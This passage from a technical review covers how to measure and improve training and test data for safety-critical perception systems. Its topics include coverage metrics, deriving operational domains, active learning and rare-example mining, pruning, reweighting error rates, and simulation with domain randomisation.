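The last row supports this explanation. By the published formula, a V of 0.0013 implies a χ² of about 3. With 100 bins, the test rejects only values above about 123, yet the researchers report that it rejected this factor. With the corrected values, V and the divergence agree on every factor that fails, and the V rating for distance to the other aircraft drops from excellent to moderate.

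Even a correct calculation only compares the data with the target distribution, which may not match real operating conditions. For relative altitude, Stefani and colleagues assumed a broad normal distribution, but acknowledge that real encounters tend to occur at small differences in height. The data may therefore resemble real flights more closely than the target does. They recommend basing targets on operational records where possible, otherwise on representative simulations, and on physical assumptions or expert judgement only if neither is available.

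They also check one factor at a time. Suppose half of a dataset's pictures should show rain and half should show night, independently of each other. If every rainy picture shows daylight and every dry one shows night, both factors match their targets, but the dataset has no rainy nights. The researchers plan to catch such gaps with a separate completeness check on pairs of factors.

### Distances, densities and the network's own features

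Bins become impractical when there are many continuous factors, since ten intervals for each of six factors make a million cells. Some researchers instead measure distances between samples, and Stefani and colleagues review several of these methods. One compares the volume of the samples' convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all, with that of the operating domain. A few extreme samples can produce a large hull that is almost empty, and adding samples inside it does not improve the score. Another method draws a sphere around each sample and counts the space inside as covered, but depending on the radius, it can give a coverage above 100%. Density estimates, which measure how closely samples cluster around each point, are more useful for finding thinly covered regions.

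These methods need numbers such as speed and altitude, but no short list of numbers describes everything relevant in a camera image. Developers can instead use the network's activations, the values it computes internally while processing the image. Sahu and Carlan describe measures based on how much of each activation's range the test images reach, and others based on "surprise", meaning how far an image's activations are from those produced by the training data. Such measures can reveal unusual images that nobody has labelled as such. But a network that has not learned to distinguish faded signs from new ones may produce similar activations for both, in which case the measures will not reveal that the dataset lacks faded signs.

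An image that produces new activations may be impossible in the real world. Sahu and Carlan altered pictures of stop signs to produce activation patterns missing from the test set, and the network then missed 98.33% of the signs, up from 3.33% before the changes. The altered pictures exposed failures, but Sahu and Carlan do not show that a camera on a road could record such pictures.

### Labelling what a fleet has recorded

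All the measures based on named conditions need someone to label each recording, which is expensive for a large fleet. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that labels driving scenes instead. Its list of conditions, taken from a US study of human driving, contains 68 types of conflict between road users, such as one vehicle turning across another's path.

The researchers, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, first trained a large vision-language model, which processes images and text, on 8,000 labelled scenes. This model then labelled another 80,000 scenes, and the smaller SCOUT network learned to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed. On 2,000 test scenes, the large model had an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT had 0.80. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) SCOUT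 took 7.3 seconds per scene, the large model 69.4 seconds and a person 10 to 15 minutes. Labelling all 90,000 scenes would take about eight days of computing with SCOUT, 72 days with the large model or at least 15,000 hours of human work.

A mostly automated system designed by experts produced the test labels. Yildiz and colleagues treat them as human labels, which overstates their reliability. The published scores are also averages over four broad groups of conflicts, so they do not show how well SCOUT finds the rarest types, which developers most need to count. If a conflict occurred in 10 of the 90,000 scenes and SCOUT falsely reported it in 0.1% of the others, it would add about 90 false cases, and an almost empty category would look fairly well covered. Developers could use SCOUT to find candidates for rare categories and have people check them, but they should not rely on its raw counts.

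### When nobody has specified the operating conditions

Coverage is the fraction of the operating conditions that a dataset represents, so measuring it requires a description of those conditions. Older systems may have no such description, and in complicated environments experts may not know which combinations of conditions are possible. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving this description, called the operational design domain, from recordings.

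Their method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, around each recorded state. The bump has a height of 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 further away. If aᵢ(x) is the height of bump i at a new state x, the method combines them as

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × … × (1 − aₙ(x))

A state x belongs to the domain if a(x) reaches a threshold. Developers use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that only a small share of valid states, say 10%, falls outside. The spacing of neighbouring samples determines how wide the bumps are. If developers know that certain states are outside the domain, the method narrows nearby bumps until those states score below a fixed limit.

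The kernel method follows the shape of the data much better than a convex hull does. In a test on the vertical collision-avoidance data, Christensen and colleagues designated one region as outside the domain. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from this region, while the kernel method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when also given examples of states to exclude. In simple two-dimensional tests, however, the kernel method was only about as accurate as the best older methods. Its main advantage over some alternatives is that the same data always produce the same domain, regardless of their order, which is useful for certification.

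The derived domain can leave out many valid states. When the researchers compared it with the known limits of the two collision-avoidance systems, more than 99% of the test states it accepted were valid. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of recorded states, it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted range. Results can also depend heavily on the width of the bumps when there are several factors and little data.

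Christensen and colleagues warn that dense data do not show that conditions are safe. If a fleet often drives too fast in fog, the method will include that behaviour in the domain, and it will leave out safe conditions that nobody recorded. Using the resulting domain to measure coverage is also circular, because a dataset will almost inevitably cover a domain derived from it. Developers therefore need either an independent description of the conditions or new recordings from actual operation.

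### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

The main objection to coverage measures is that researchers have seldom shown that a higher score leads to fewer failures. Sahu and Carlan wrote in 2024 that there was "still no indication" of how measures of data quality help to detect or reduce defects. Their own experiments show that testing a missing condition can expose a weakness. However, the railway images had 99.7% coverage just before the fog test, so the score did not predict the weakness that the test exposed.

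In a more direct test, Bernhard compared several ways of choosing test cases for the pedestrian detector, with 1,000 simulated runs in each of eight traffic scenarios. A run counted as a failure if the car hit the pedestrian or came very close, with a penalty for false detections. The pairwise plan covered all 8,102 pairs of values. Random testing covered fewer, and adaptive searches, which use earlier results to choose the next cases, covered fewer still.

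| Choice of test cases | Pairs covered | Failures in 8,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise plan | 100% | 9 |
| Random | 79% | 13 |
| Evolutionary search | 54–59% | 298 |
| Search guided by a neural network | 67–73% | 339 |

The difference between 9 and 13 failures is too small to show that random testing was better, but the extra coverage brought no visible benefit. The totals for the adaptive searches somewhat overstate how many different weaknesses they found, because these methods tend to find the same weakness repeatedly. In one scenario, 80 of the 91 failures from the evolutionary search had the sun at the same height. Still, the evolutionary search found at least one failure in each of the eight scenarios, while the pairwise plan found none in four of them.

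These figures concern test data. For training data, Bernhard retrained the detector once with images from the random runs and once with images from the search guided by a neural network, after removing images in which a person could not see the pedestrian. He then ran all three versions on the same cases in four new scenarios. The original detector failed 155 times, the one retrained with images from the random runs 66 times, and the one retrained with images from the search 38 times. The search runs had covered fewer pairs than the random runs, so the training data with lower coverage produced the better detector here. This was a single experiment, done entirely in simulation, and one scenario accounts for 19 of the 28 extra failures of the detector retrained with images from the random runs.

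## Which recorded data should be labelled and kept?

A fleet of cars records far more than anyone can label. NVIDIA trained its driving network Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of curated recordings. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026), which describes an open driving model, says the company probably picked them from more than a million hours. If so, it left out over 90% of its recordings. Developers choose which data to keep both before and after labelling.

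### Random sampling

The simplest method is to draw recordings at random, giving each the same chance. On average, every condition then makes up the same share of the sample as of the recordings, including conditions nobody has thought to name. If 1% of the recordings show fog, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 foggy ones, and 19 times out of 20 the number is between 80 and 120. An error rate measured on the sample is also an unbiased estimate of the error rate on all the recordings.

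This guarantee applies only to the recorded data, so if a fleet never drove in snow, the recordings will contain no snowy scenes. Developers also need to sample whole drives or widely separated moments, because 10,000 frames contain much less information if they come from 100 drives than if they come from 10,000.

More elaborate methods of choosing what to label do not always beat random sampling, even though random sampling wastes labels on ordinary driving. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on wildlife data, cites one study in which choosing samples the model was uncertain about did worse than random choice for much of the training, and another in which choosing varied samples needed just as many labels as random choice. The review recommends comparing any method with several random draws, because the reported results of random sampling differ by up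 to 13% between studies that used the same data and settings.

### Choosing what the network is unsure about

In active learning, developers train the network on a small labelled set, then score every unlabelled image by how uncertain the network is about it. They send the highest-scoring images to labellers, retrain the network and repeat.

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, built such a system at NVIDIA. They trained six networks independently and had each one estimate, for every patch of an image, the probability p that it contained a given kind of object. The uncertainty of a single estimate is its entropy:

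H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. Their preferred score, called mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree:

mutual information = H(average of the p values) − average of the H(p) values

If every network gives a patch 0.5, the score is zero because the patch is equally ambiguous to all of them. If half give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the average is still 0.5 but the score is 0.71 bits. An image's score is its highest patch score.

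The researchers tested this on 847,000 labelled images. They started with 100,000 chosen at random, treated the rest as unlabelled and added 200,000 in each round. In one version, the system could also choose images already in the training set, so that difficult ones appeared more than once. The scores below are mean average precision, weighted over object sizes.

| Training set | Random | Active, new images only | Active, repeats allowed |
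|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 (277,000 different images) |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 (355,000) |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 (402,000) |

Without repeats, the advantage over random choice fell from 3.2 points to 0.3. Some of this fall was inevitable, because by the last round both methods had selected most of the available images. With repeats, the network used less than half of the labels and scored 4.2 points more than one trained on the whole dataset. The largest gain over random choice was on bicycles, from 56.5 to 65.3, while the score for cars barely changed. However, Haussmann and colleagues did not try repeating the difficult images in a random selection, so much of the final gain may come from the repetition and not from the choice of what to label.

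Uncertain images also tend to be crowded, so they take more work to label. In a separate comparison of scoring methods, the images chosen by mutual information contained 4.8 million boxes, compared with 3.7 million in the random selection. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) measured labelling effort in boxes instead of images, and on one of its two detectors, leading methods that select whole images no longer beat random selection. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) also compares methods by the number of labelled objects.

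For safety, the worst weakness of ranking images by disagreement is that it misses confident mistakes shared by all the networks. If all six networks give a probability of 0.01 to a patch that shows a wheelchair user, they agree perfectly, so the image goes to the bottom of the ranking.

### Choosing for variety

A ranking by uncertainty can fill the labelling budget with near-copies, since successive frames of one video get similar scores. Core-set selection avoids this by looking for a small set that covers the whole collection. A network first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together. Developers then repeatedly add the image that is furthest from everything already selected:

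next image = the x for which the distance to its nearest selected image is largest

*Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) describes this as a greedy furthest-first strategy. Haussmann and colleagues multiplied the distance by the uncertainty score. When they added 10,000 images, this combination scored up to 71.3, compared with 70.4 for uncertainty alone and 69.7 for random choice.

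The image furthest from all others may be rare and valuable, or it may show only a dirty lens. A related method, facility location, measures how similar each image is to its nearest selected image, and chooses the selection that maximises the total. An isolated image adds only one term to this total, so it has much less influence on the selection. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three-dimensional scans of real objects. With 150 training scans, accuracy was 36% using the furthest-first method and 56% using facility location. Outliers are a likely reason for the difference, although the comparison did not isolate their effect.

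Like coverage measures based on a network's activations, both methods miss any difference between images that the network has not learned to represent.

### Mining for rare examples

Class labels do not reveal every rarity. A truck with a strange load and an ordinary hatchback may both have the label "vehicle". Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, developed a way to find such objects at Waymo. Their detector draws boxes around objects in lidar data, and they take its internal features for each box. A second network, called a normalizing flow, learns how densely these features occur, which gives every object x a rareness score:

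rareness = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the estimated density. The system sends the rarest object to a person, who labels it through the whole recording. It then removes other detections of the same object and moves on to the next, until the budget runs out. A separate automatic labeller handles everything else.

The Waymo researchers started with labels for 10% of a public dataset and chose about 3% of the remaining objects, 1,268 in all. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a check, because these are rare and easy to count.

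| Method | Share of large vehicles among the chosen objects |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between five networks | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without distant or sparsely scanned objects | 24.6% |
| Rareness score | 30.6% |

Combining the rareness score with the filter for distant and sparse objects raised the share to 31.9%. Retraining with the extra labels raised average precision on large vehicles from 43.6 to about 57, close to the 60.2 of a detector trained on human labels for all the data. With the budget doubled to 6%, the retrained detector matched the fully labelled one.

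Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. More data can help with a rare object, but a car hidden behind a wall returns too few lidar points for any amount of data to make it clear. When they used the true labels to pick objects that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about, the selection favoured hard cases and did not improve the detector. Their filter therefore removes objects with 200 or fewer lidar points and those at least 50 metres away. This worked well in the experiment, but developers should check the limits against their own safety requirements before using them. With these limits, a stop-sign detector that has to work at 80 metres, like the one in Hawkins's example, would get no mined examples from between 50 and 80 metres.

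The method scores only boxes that the detector has drawn, so an object the detector misses gets no score. The rarest examples it found in Waymo's data also included wrongly labelled boxes. A person should check unusual samples before anyone trains on them, particularly since tampered samples may also look unusual.

### Searching for known gaps and failures

When developers know what their training data lacks, they can search their recordings for it. Some vision-language models are trained on captioned images to give each picture an embedding close to that of its caption. Developers can enter a description, such as "wheelchair user crossing at night", or an example picture, and retrieve the recordings with the closest embeddings. They can also use this measure of similarity to filter generated images.

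Suppose 100 out of a million images show wheelchair users after dark, and 80 of them are among the 1,000 closest matches to a text query. People then check 1,000 images instead of a million, but they do not know that 20 are missing. If they checked another 10,000 images at random, they would find only 0.2 of these on average. The missing images may well be the hardest to recognise, such as those with a small, dark figure at the edge, because one embedding summarises the whole scene. Text search is also limited to situations that somebody thinks of describing.

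Developers can instead start from the network's errors. They run it on labelled data, collect the failures, group those with similar embeddings and look for unlabelled recordings close to each group. If one group contains many missed stop signs that are faded and beside hedges, they label more pictures like these. Either the fading or the hedges could have caused the errors, so developers should test each separately before spending the labelling budget. Clustering is also least reliable for rare cases. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) notes that on unbalanced data, clustering can split a common class into several clusters and merge neighbouring rare classes into one.

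Data attribution goes a step further and estimates which training samples affect a given result. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, describe one such measure, the influence of training sample i on test sample j:

influence = P(correct on j, with i in the training data) − P(correct on j, without i)

A strongly negative value suggests that sample i is misleading, perhaps because its label is wrong. A positive value means that the sample helps, so developers can look for more like it. To estimate these probabilities directly, they have to train many networks on different subsets, which takes a great deal of computation for a large dataset.

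Influence can also mislead when samples resemble each other. If a dataset has exactly two pictures of a certain faded sign, removing either one changes little, because the network can learn from the other. Both pictures therefore have an influence near zero, but a developer who discards both leaves the network with no examples of that sign.

### Balancing classes and groups

Another approach is to fix how many samples each class gets. Zhao and colleagues derived the best division of a fixed budget under the assumption that the error on class y falls in proportion to c/m^γ, where m is the number of samples and c reflects how difficult the class is:

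m is proportional to (c × π)^(1/(1 + γ))

Here π is the class's weight in the final score. For random samples, γ is typically ½, which makes the exponent ⅔. If the weights are frequencies, a class that is 1,000 times as common as another and equally difficult should get only 100 times as many samples. The derivation works for any weights, so safety engineers could weight each class by its frequency multiplied by its severity.

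How hard each class is to learn matters even when all classes are equally common. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) first trains a network on all the data, measures its error on each class, and then keeps a fraction of each class in proportion to that error. If two classes of equal size have errors of 10% and 30% and the developers want to keep half of the data, they keep 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one, chosen at random within each. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, this raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% with half of the data removed, but average accuracy fell by just under 6 percentage points.

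Balancing by class needs reliable labels, or at least good guesses, and it protects only groups that are defined as classes. A dataset with equal numbers of cars and pedestrians may still contain few wheelchair users. Repeating ten pictures of wheelchair users a hundred times gives them more weight in training but adds no new scenes.

### Does pruning harm rare classes?

Pruning means removing samples that add little, and driving data contain many of these. A camera that takes ten frames per second produces 600 nearly identical pictures while the car waits a minute at a red light.

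Sorscher and colleagues made pruning popular with a study that removed 20% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with almost no loss of accuracy. Their method groups the embeddings into clusters and discards the pictures closest to the cluster centres as the most typical. According to their theory for a simple classifier, it is better to keep hard samples when data are plentiful and easy ones when data are scarce, because a network has to learn the basics before exceptions help it. The theory also predicts that an inaccurate difficulty score limits how much data one can usefully remove. If the scoring network's decision boundary is 20 degrees off the true one, cutting a very large dataset to less than 46% of its original size brings no further benefit.

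In one study, every pruning score tested on ImageNet made class imbalance worse, so the researchers partly rebalanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments. With this rebalancing, a preliminary check found no substantial differences in how pruning affected individual classes. Two years later, Vysogorets and colleagues tested a leading method that keeps samples whose predictions fluctuate during training. It was arguably the best on average accuracy in some tests, but it removed entire classes when it reduced CIFAR-100 to 10% of its size. CIFAR-100 has equal numbers of each class, so the method created this imbalance.

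Zhao and colleagues examined ShapeNet55, an unbalanced dataset of almost 42,000 training models in 55 object classes, with between 44 and 6,747 models in each class. They kept 1,100 models and measured both overall accuracy and the plain average of the accuracies for each class.

| How they chose the 1,100 models | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 60% | 25% |
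| Facility location | 88% | 73% |
| Facility location, with 60% of places shared out among the classes | 86% | 80% |
| Class quotas, filled using a difficulty score | 83% | 79% |
| DRoP | 55% | 61% |

Choosing by loss led to very poor accuracy on the rare classes, while reserving places for every class raised mean class accuracy by 7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 2. DRoP did worse than simple quotas here, although it had worked well in its own tests, where the classes were mostly balanced and much more of the data was kept. Every network in this comparison also learned from a network trained on the full dataset, so the results are probably better than training on 1,100 models alone would produce.

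These cuts are extreme, leaving less than 3% of the data. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based methods are generally unsuitable when developers keep about 30% of the data or less. Some newer methods avoid the damage. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), pruning removed mostly samples from common classes and rarely those from scarce ones. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning* used a small labelled subset to guide which samples to keep from a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, and in some cases did better than a fully supervised baseline. Its test set had equal numbers of each class, so harm to the rare classes would have lowered the score.

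Moderate pruning of driving data seems to do little harm to average performance. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) removed up to 40% of nuPlan, a set of recorded drives, without loss of performance, though it describes its experiments as limited in scope. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) removed duplicate labels where two cameras' views overlap, and detection stayed close to its original level or improved. But average performance can stay the same while performance on rare objects falls sharply, and *AdaDeDup* (2025), which tests pruning for object detectors, warns that some methods that need little computation may discard rare samples.

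Pruning can therefore spare rare classes, but scores based on loss or uncertainty often harm them when developers remove a large share of the data and set no minimum for each class. A minimum protects only groups that have their own label. It would not stop a method from discarding most of the large vehicles in Waymo's data, which share a label with ordinary cars. Developers should therefore also measure performance on such groups before and after pruning.

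### Learning from a fleet's failures

Once cars are in service, developers can use their failures to choose new data. Software flags situations where the network may have been wrong, people correct the labels, and developers retrain the network and send the new version to the cars. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel. They report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. They also report that Waymo uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles, then feeds those cases into a simulator for further training.

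The loop depends on triggers, which are rules for flagging recordings. A trigger might flag hard braking, a driver taking over or a disagreement between camera and lidar. If a car fails to detect a person on the pavement who never steps into the road, nothing unusual happens and no trigger fires, even though the same failure could kill someone who did step out.

This blind spot can also make progress look greater than it is. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures of a type that triggers catch 90% of the time and 1,000 of a type they catch 1% of the time. Developers see 900 of the first type and 10 of the second. Retraining then eliminates 90% of the first type and none of the second. Flagged failures fall by 89%, from 910 to 100, but actual failures fall by only 45%, from 2,000 to 1,100.

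Developers can look for silent failures by labelling a random sample of recordings that no trigger flagged. If they check n independent recordings and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 recordings, that limit is about one in a thousand, which is useful for common failures but much too weak for very rare ones. Developers can also run a larger network over the recordings afterwards and compare its output with the car's. This takes little work, but the larger network may make the same mistakes. In Waymo's mining experiment, a detector trained largely on automatic labels did as well as one trained on human labels at detecting ordinary vehicles, but much worse at detecting large ones.

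### How selection distorts measurement

Developers get the wrong error rate if they simply average over a selected dataset. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving but 30% of the test set, because developers searched for it, and the network makes errors on 20% of foggy images and 2% of the others. The average error rate on the test set is then 7.4%, but the rate in actual driving is about 2.2%.

raw error = 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4%

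reweighted error = 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.18%

The raw figure is more than three times too high. It would also change if the developers added more foggy images, even if the network stayed the same. The second calculation weights each condition by its share of real driving, which is the same as weighting each foggy image by 0.01/0.30 and every other image by 0.99/0.70. Vysogorets and colleagues likewise weight each group's accuracy by its original share when they test on bird pictures with rare combinations of bird and background.

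Reweighting by condition is correct only if the images within each condition are typical of it. If developers had also picked the clear-weather images for their difficulty, and the true error rate in clear weather was 1%, the correct overall error rate would be 1.19% and the reweighted estimate would be nearly double that. Developers can correct for this by weighting each image by one divided by its chance of selection, provided that chance is known and non-zero for every image. If they take only the highest-ranked images, the others have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make up for their absence.

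NVIDIA's researchers compared active learning with selection by human experts. From 2 million night-time images, the system and the experts each chose 19,000 to improve the detection of pedestrians and bicycles. The researchers held back a tenth of each selection for testing. On the combined test images, the active selection improved bicycle detection by 5.9% and the manual selection by 1.4%. On the manually chosen test images, the improvements were 3.2% and 2.3%. Active learning did better in both tests, but its improvement fell from more than four times that of the manual selection to about 1.4 times. On the original, general test set, the new networks performed about as well as the old one. None of these tests used night-time images drawn at random, so they do not show how much either selection would help in ordinary night driving.

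Developers who want an overall error rate should therefore either reweight their results, using the known share of each condition and the chances of selection, or keep a separate, randomly drawn test set. The random set is safer because it needs no list of conditions, but it measures rare conditions poorly. About 100 of 10,000 random images would show fog, so an error rate of 20% in fog would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. The selected set would have 3,000 foggy images and a standard error of 0.7 points, provided those images were typical of foggy ones. Developers with both sets can take the overall rate from the random set and the rate in fog from the selected set.

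## How do simulators make training data?

A simulator can generate labelled scenes that no vehicle fleet has recorded, such as a child running out from behind a parked van at dusk.

### From parameters to a labelled image

A simulator starts with a list of parameters, such as the road's width, the sun's height and the number of cars and pedestrians. For *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) gave each of these parameters a probability distribution. For each of the 25,000 street images, their program drew new values and built a new three-dimensional world from them. To create the scene of the child at dusk, such a program might put a van at the kerb and a child 1.1 metres tall beside it, 18 metres from the camera.

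The renderer then calculates how much light reaches each pixel. Game engines use fast approximations for this. Synscapes uses path tracing, a slower technique from the film industry that follows many possible paths of light between the sky, the surfaces and the camera. A model of the lens scatters some of the light, and a model of the sensor adds noise and converts the light into pixel values.

The program knows where everything is, so it can calculate the labels. In a simple camera model,

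height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall and 18 metres from the camera is 1,000 × 1.1 / 18 ≈ 61 pixels tall in the image. The simulator also records the first surface in each pixel's line of sight, which gives the pixel's class, the object it belongs to and its distance from the camera. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) points out that some of these labels, such as distances for a whole image, are very hard to produce by hand.

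Much of the simulation software is free. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open driving simulator in which users choose the sensors and the weather, and researchers still build on it. *Build Your Own Training Data* (Laux, Schirmer and colleagues, 2022) used a game engine to make aerial pictures of people, producing one or two per second on an ordinary workstation.

Developers can check how realistic such images are by running them through a network trained on real photographs. Wrenninge and Unger did this with a network that assigns every pixel to a class. The average overlap between its predicted areas and the true ones was 79% on real photographs, 64% on Synscapes, 46% on images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* and 24% on an older game-engine dataset. Better rendering probably explains part of this ranking, but the datasets also show different scenes, some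 of which may be harder. The drop also differed greatly between classes. From real photographs to Synscapes, the overlap fell from 82% to 79% for people and from 89% to 16% for buses.

### Exact labels and human labels

Simulated labels describe the simulated scene exactly, but a person looking at the image might label it differently. If a van completely hides a child, the simulator still has the child's coordinates and can draw a box around them, whereas a person would see only the van. If developers keep that box, training penalises the network for not detecting a child who isn't visible in the image, and the network may start to report children behind vans at random.

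Removing hidden objects can cause the opposite error. Synscapes may omit people and vehicles that are more than 99% hidden from its list of objects, even if a few of their pixels are visible. A nearby pedestrian who would cover 20,000 pixels when fully visible could still have almost 200 pixels in the picture but no entry in the list.

Laux and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center had more trouble with visibility. They wanted an unmanned helicopter to check that nobody was below before it dropped aid packages. Their simulator made a second version of each picture with people in white and everything else in black, and their software drew a box around each white patch. It discarded very small patches, and people standing close together could end up in one box. Someone in deep shadow was as white as anyone else, even if barely visible in the actual picture. The researchers tried rendering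 each scene again without the people, to measure each person's visibility from the difference between the two pictures. This failed because the leaves and shadows also changed between renderings. In a preliminary test on only 81 images, two-thirds of them synthetic, extra training on the simulator's pictures made a detector worse.

Human labels do not follow a single standard either. *Improving Face Detection Performance with 3D-Rendered Synthetic Data* (2018) describes one dataset that boxes the whole of a partly hidden face, another that often boxes only the visible part, and a third with square boxes that can include background. If a wall hides the lower half of a pedestrian, a box around the whole body and a box around the visible half have an intersection over union of 0.5. A detector that follows one convention may therefore fail a test that uses the other.

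Developers should write one labelling rule, including how much of an object must be visible, and apply it to both real and synthetic images. For existing datasets with different rules, *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) trains a model to translate labels from one convention to another. If the rule covers the hidden parts of objects, neither real nor synthetic images are a fully reliable source of labels. *Segment Anything, Even Occluded* (2025) notes that people make mistakes when they estimate hidden parts, and that synthetic scenes may not show objects hiding each other as they do in reality.

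### Choosing the parameter values

Uniform sampling makes every value in a range equally likely, but the resulting scenes depend on which quantity developers sample. If they place pedestrians uniformly between 10 and 100 metres away, half will be more than 55 metres away. If they instead sample the pedestrian's height in pixels uniformly, over the same range of distances, half will be within about 18 metres.

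Wrenninge and Unger vary each parameter independently, so they can compare images set at sunrise and at noon without one group also having more traffic. But this removes correlations that exist in reality, such as the one between the time of day and the number of pedestrians, so the dataset is not representative.

Developers who want a representative dataset can take the frequencies from real records. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, collected the positions that aircraft broadcast while landing at Lisbon. They kept only aircraft that were within 16.6 kilometres of the runway, below 3,000 metres and descending steadily towards it. They compared three ways of choosing positions for 8,000 simulated pictures. Two used normal distributions fitted to the aircraft's altitude and sideways position at each distance from the runway. The third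 picked a recorded position at random and moved it by up to 20 metres in each direction.

The normal distributions are symmetrical, so they created approaches on the side of the runway's centreline where no aircraft had flown. They also left out some late turns towards the runway. Moving recorded positions avoided both problems and gave the most accurate detector of the three. However, all the training pictures showed Lisbon under a cloudless sky at 14:00. When the researchers varied other conditions one at a time, they found that varying the airport mattered most. Realistic flight paths therefore did not make up for having only one airport.

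Some developers sample according to what the network needs to learn. *Digital reality* describes a model-based approach that starts with the same number of synthetic scenes for each class. After a first round of training, developers can add random scenes from the classes the network confuses or, if they have stored the parameters of every image, create scenes with parameters close to those of known errors. They can also make pairs of scenes that differ in only one parameter but have different correct answers. For a network that detects whether a person is on the road, one image might show someone just behind the kerb and the other the same person just in front of it. As with selected recordings, developers need to reweight an error rate measured on a dataset built around errors.

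### Domain randomisation

Even careful rendering does not exactly match a real camera. Domain randomisation uses extreme variety instead of realism, on the theory that a network trained on enough different simulated worlds will treat the real world as one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wrote the standard reference, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, but they credit several earlier projects with the idea, including one that trained a drone in simulation to avoid collisions in real hallways.

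Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate a small geometric block on a table from a single webcam image. For each training picture, their program chose a new position for the block and added up to ten other objects. It gave every surface a random plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a chequered pattern. It also varied the number, position and shininess of the lights, and moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres.

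If s stands for the positions of the objects and r for the random colours, lights and camera settings, training reduces

average over s and r of ℓ(f(image(s, r)), position(s))

The program picks the colours independently of the block's position, so they give no information about where the block is. Training therefore favours a network that relies on the block's shape, which can be right for all values of r, over one that relies on finding a red patch, which will be wrong for most of them. If a real photograph differs from the simulated ones only in ways that resemble a change in r, the network should still find the block.

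On 480 real photographs, the average error was about 1.5 cm, and a robot using the two most consistent detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures, so the network did not handle real photographs as well as it handled variations in the simulation. For one partly hidden shape in the real photographs, the mean error was 3.2 cm with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, which suggests that a few estimates were very far off.

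The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the mean error on real photographs.

| Training | Block alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No added image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No other objects in training | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

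When the training pictures varied in every other way but contained no other objects, the network could still locate a lone block but did badly once other objects appeared. Accuracy also fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 different textures. With 1,000 textures, a network trained on 1,000 pictures did about as well as one trained on 10,000.

Domain randomisation can also fail when every simulated picture shares a flaw. If all the edges are perfectly sharp, the network may learn to depend on sharp edges, even if the colours and lighting vary. Developers also have to avoid randomising anything that carries meaning. A network cannot learn the difference between a red and a green traffic light from pictures in which the lights have random colours.

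### Keeping some structure

Placing objects at random removes useful context. Cars are usually on roads and pedestrians on pavements, which helps a network recognise a small, blurred figure. Structured randomisation keeps these relationships. A program might choose a type of road, add lanes and put cars in them facing the right way, while varying colours and lighting freely. But a network trained only on sensible scenes may miss a person lying on a motorway, so developers should include some unusual placements.

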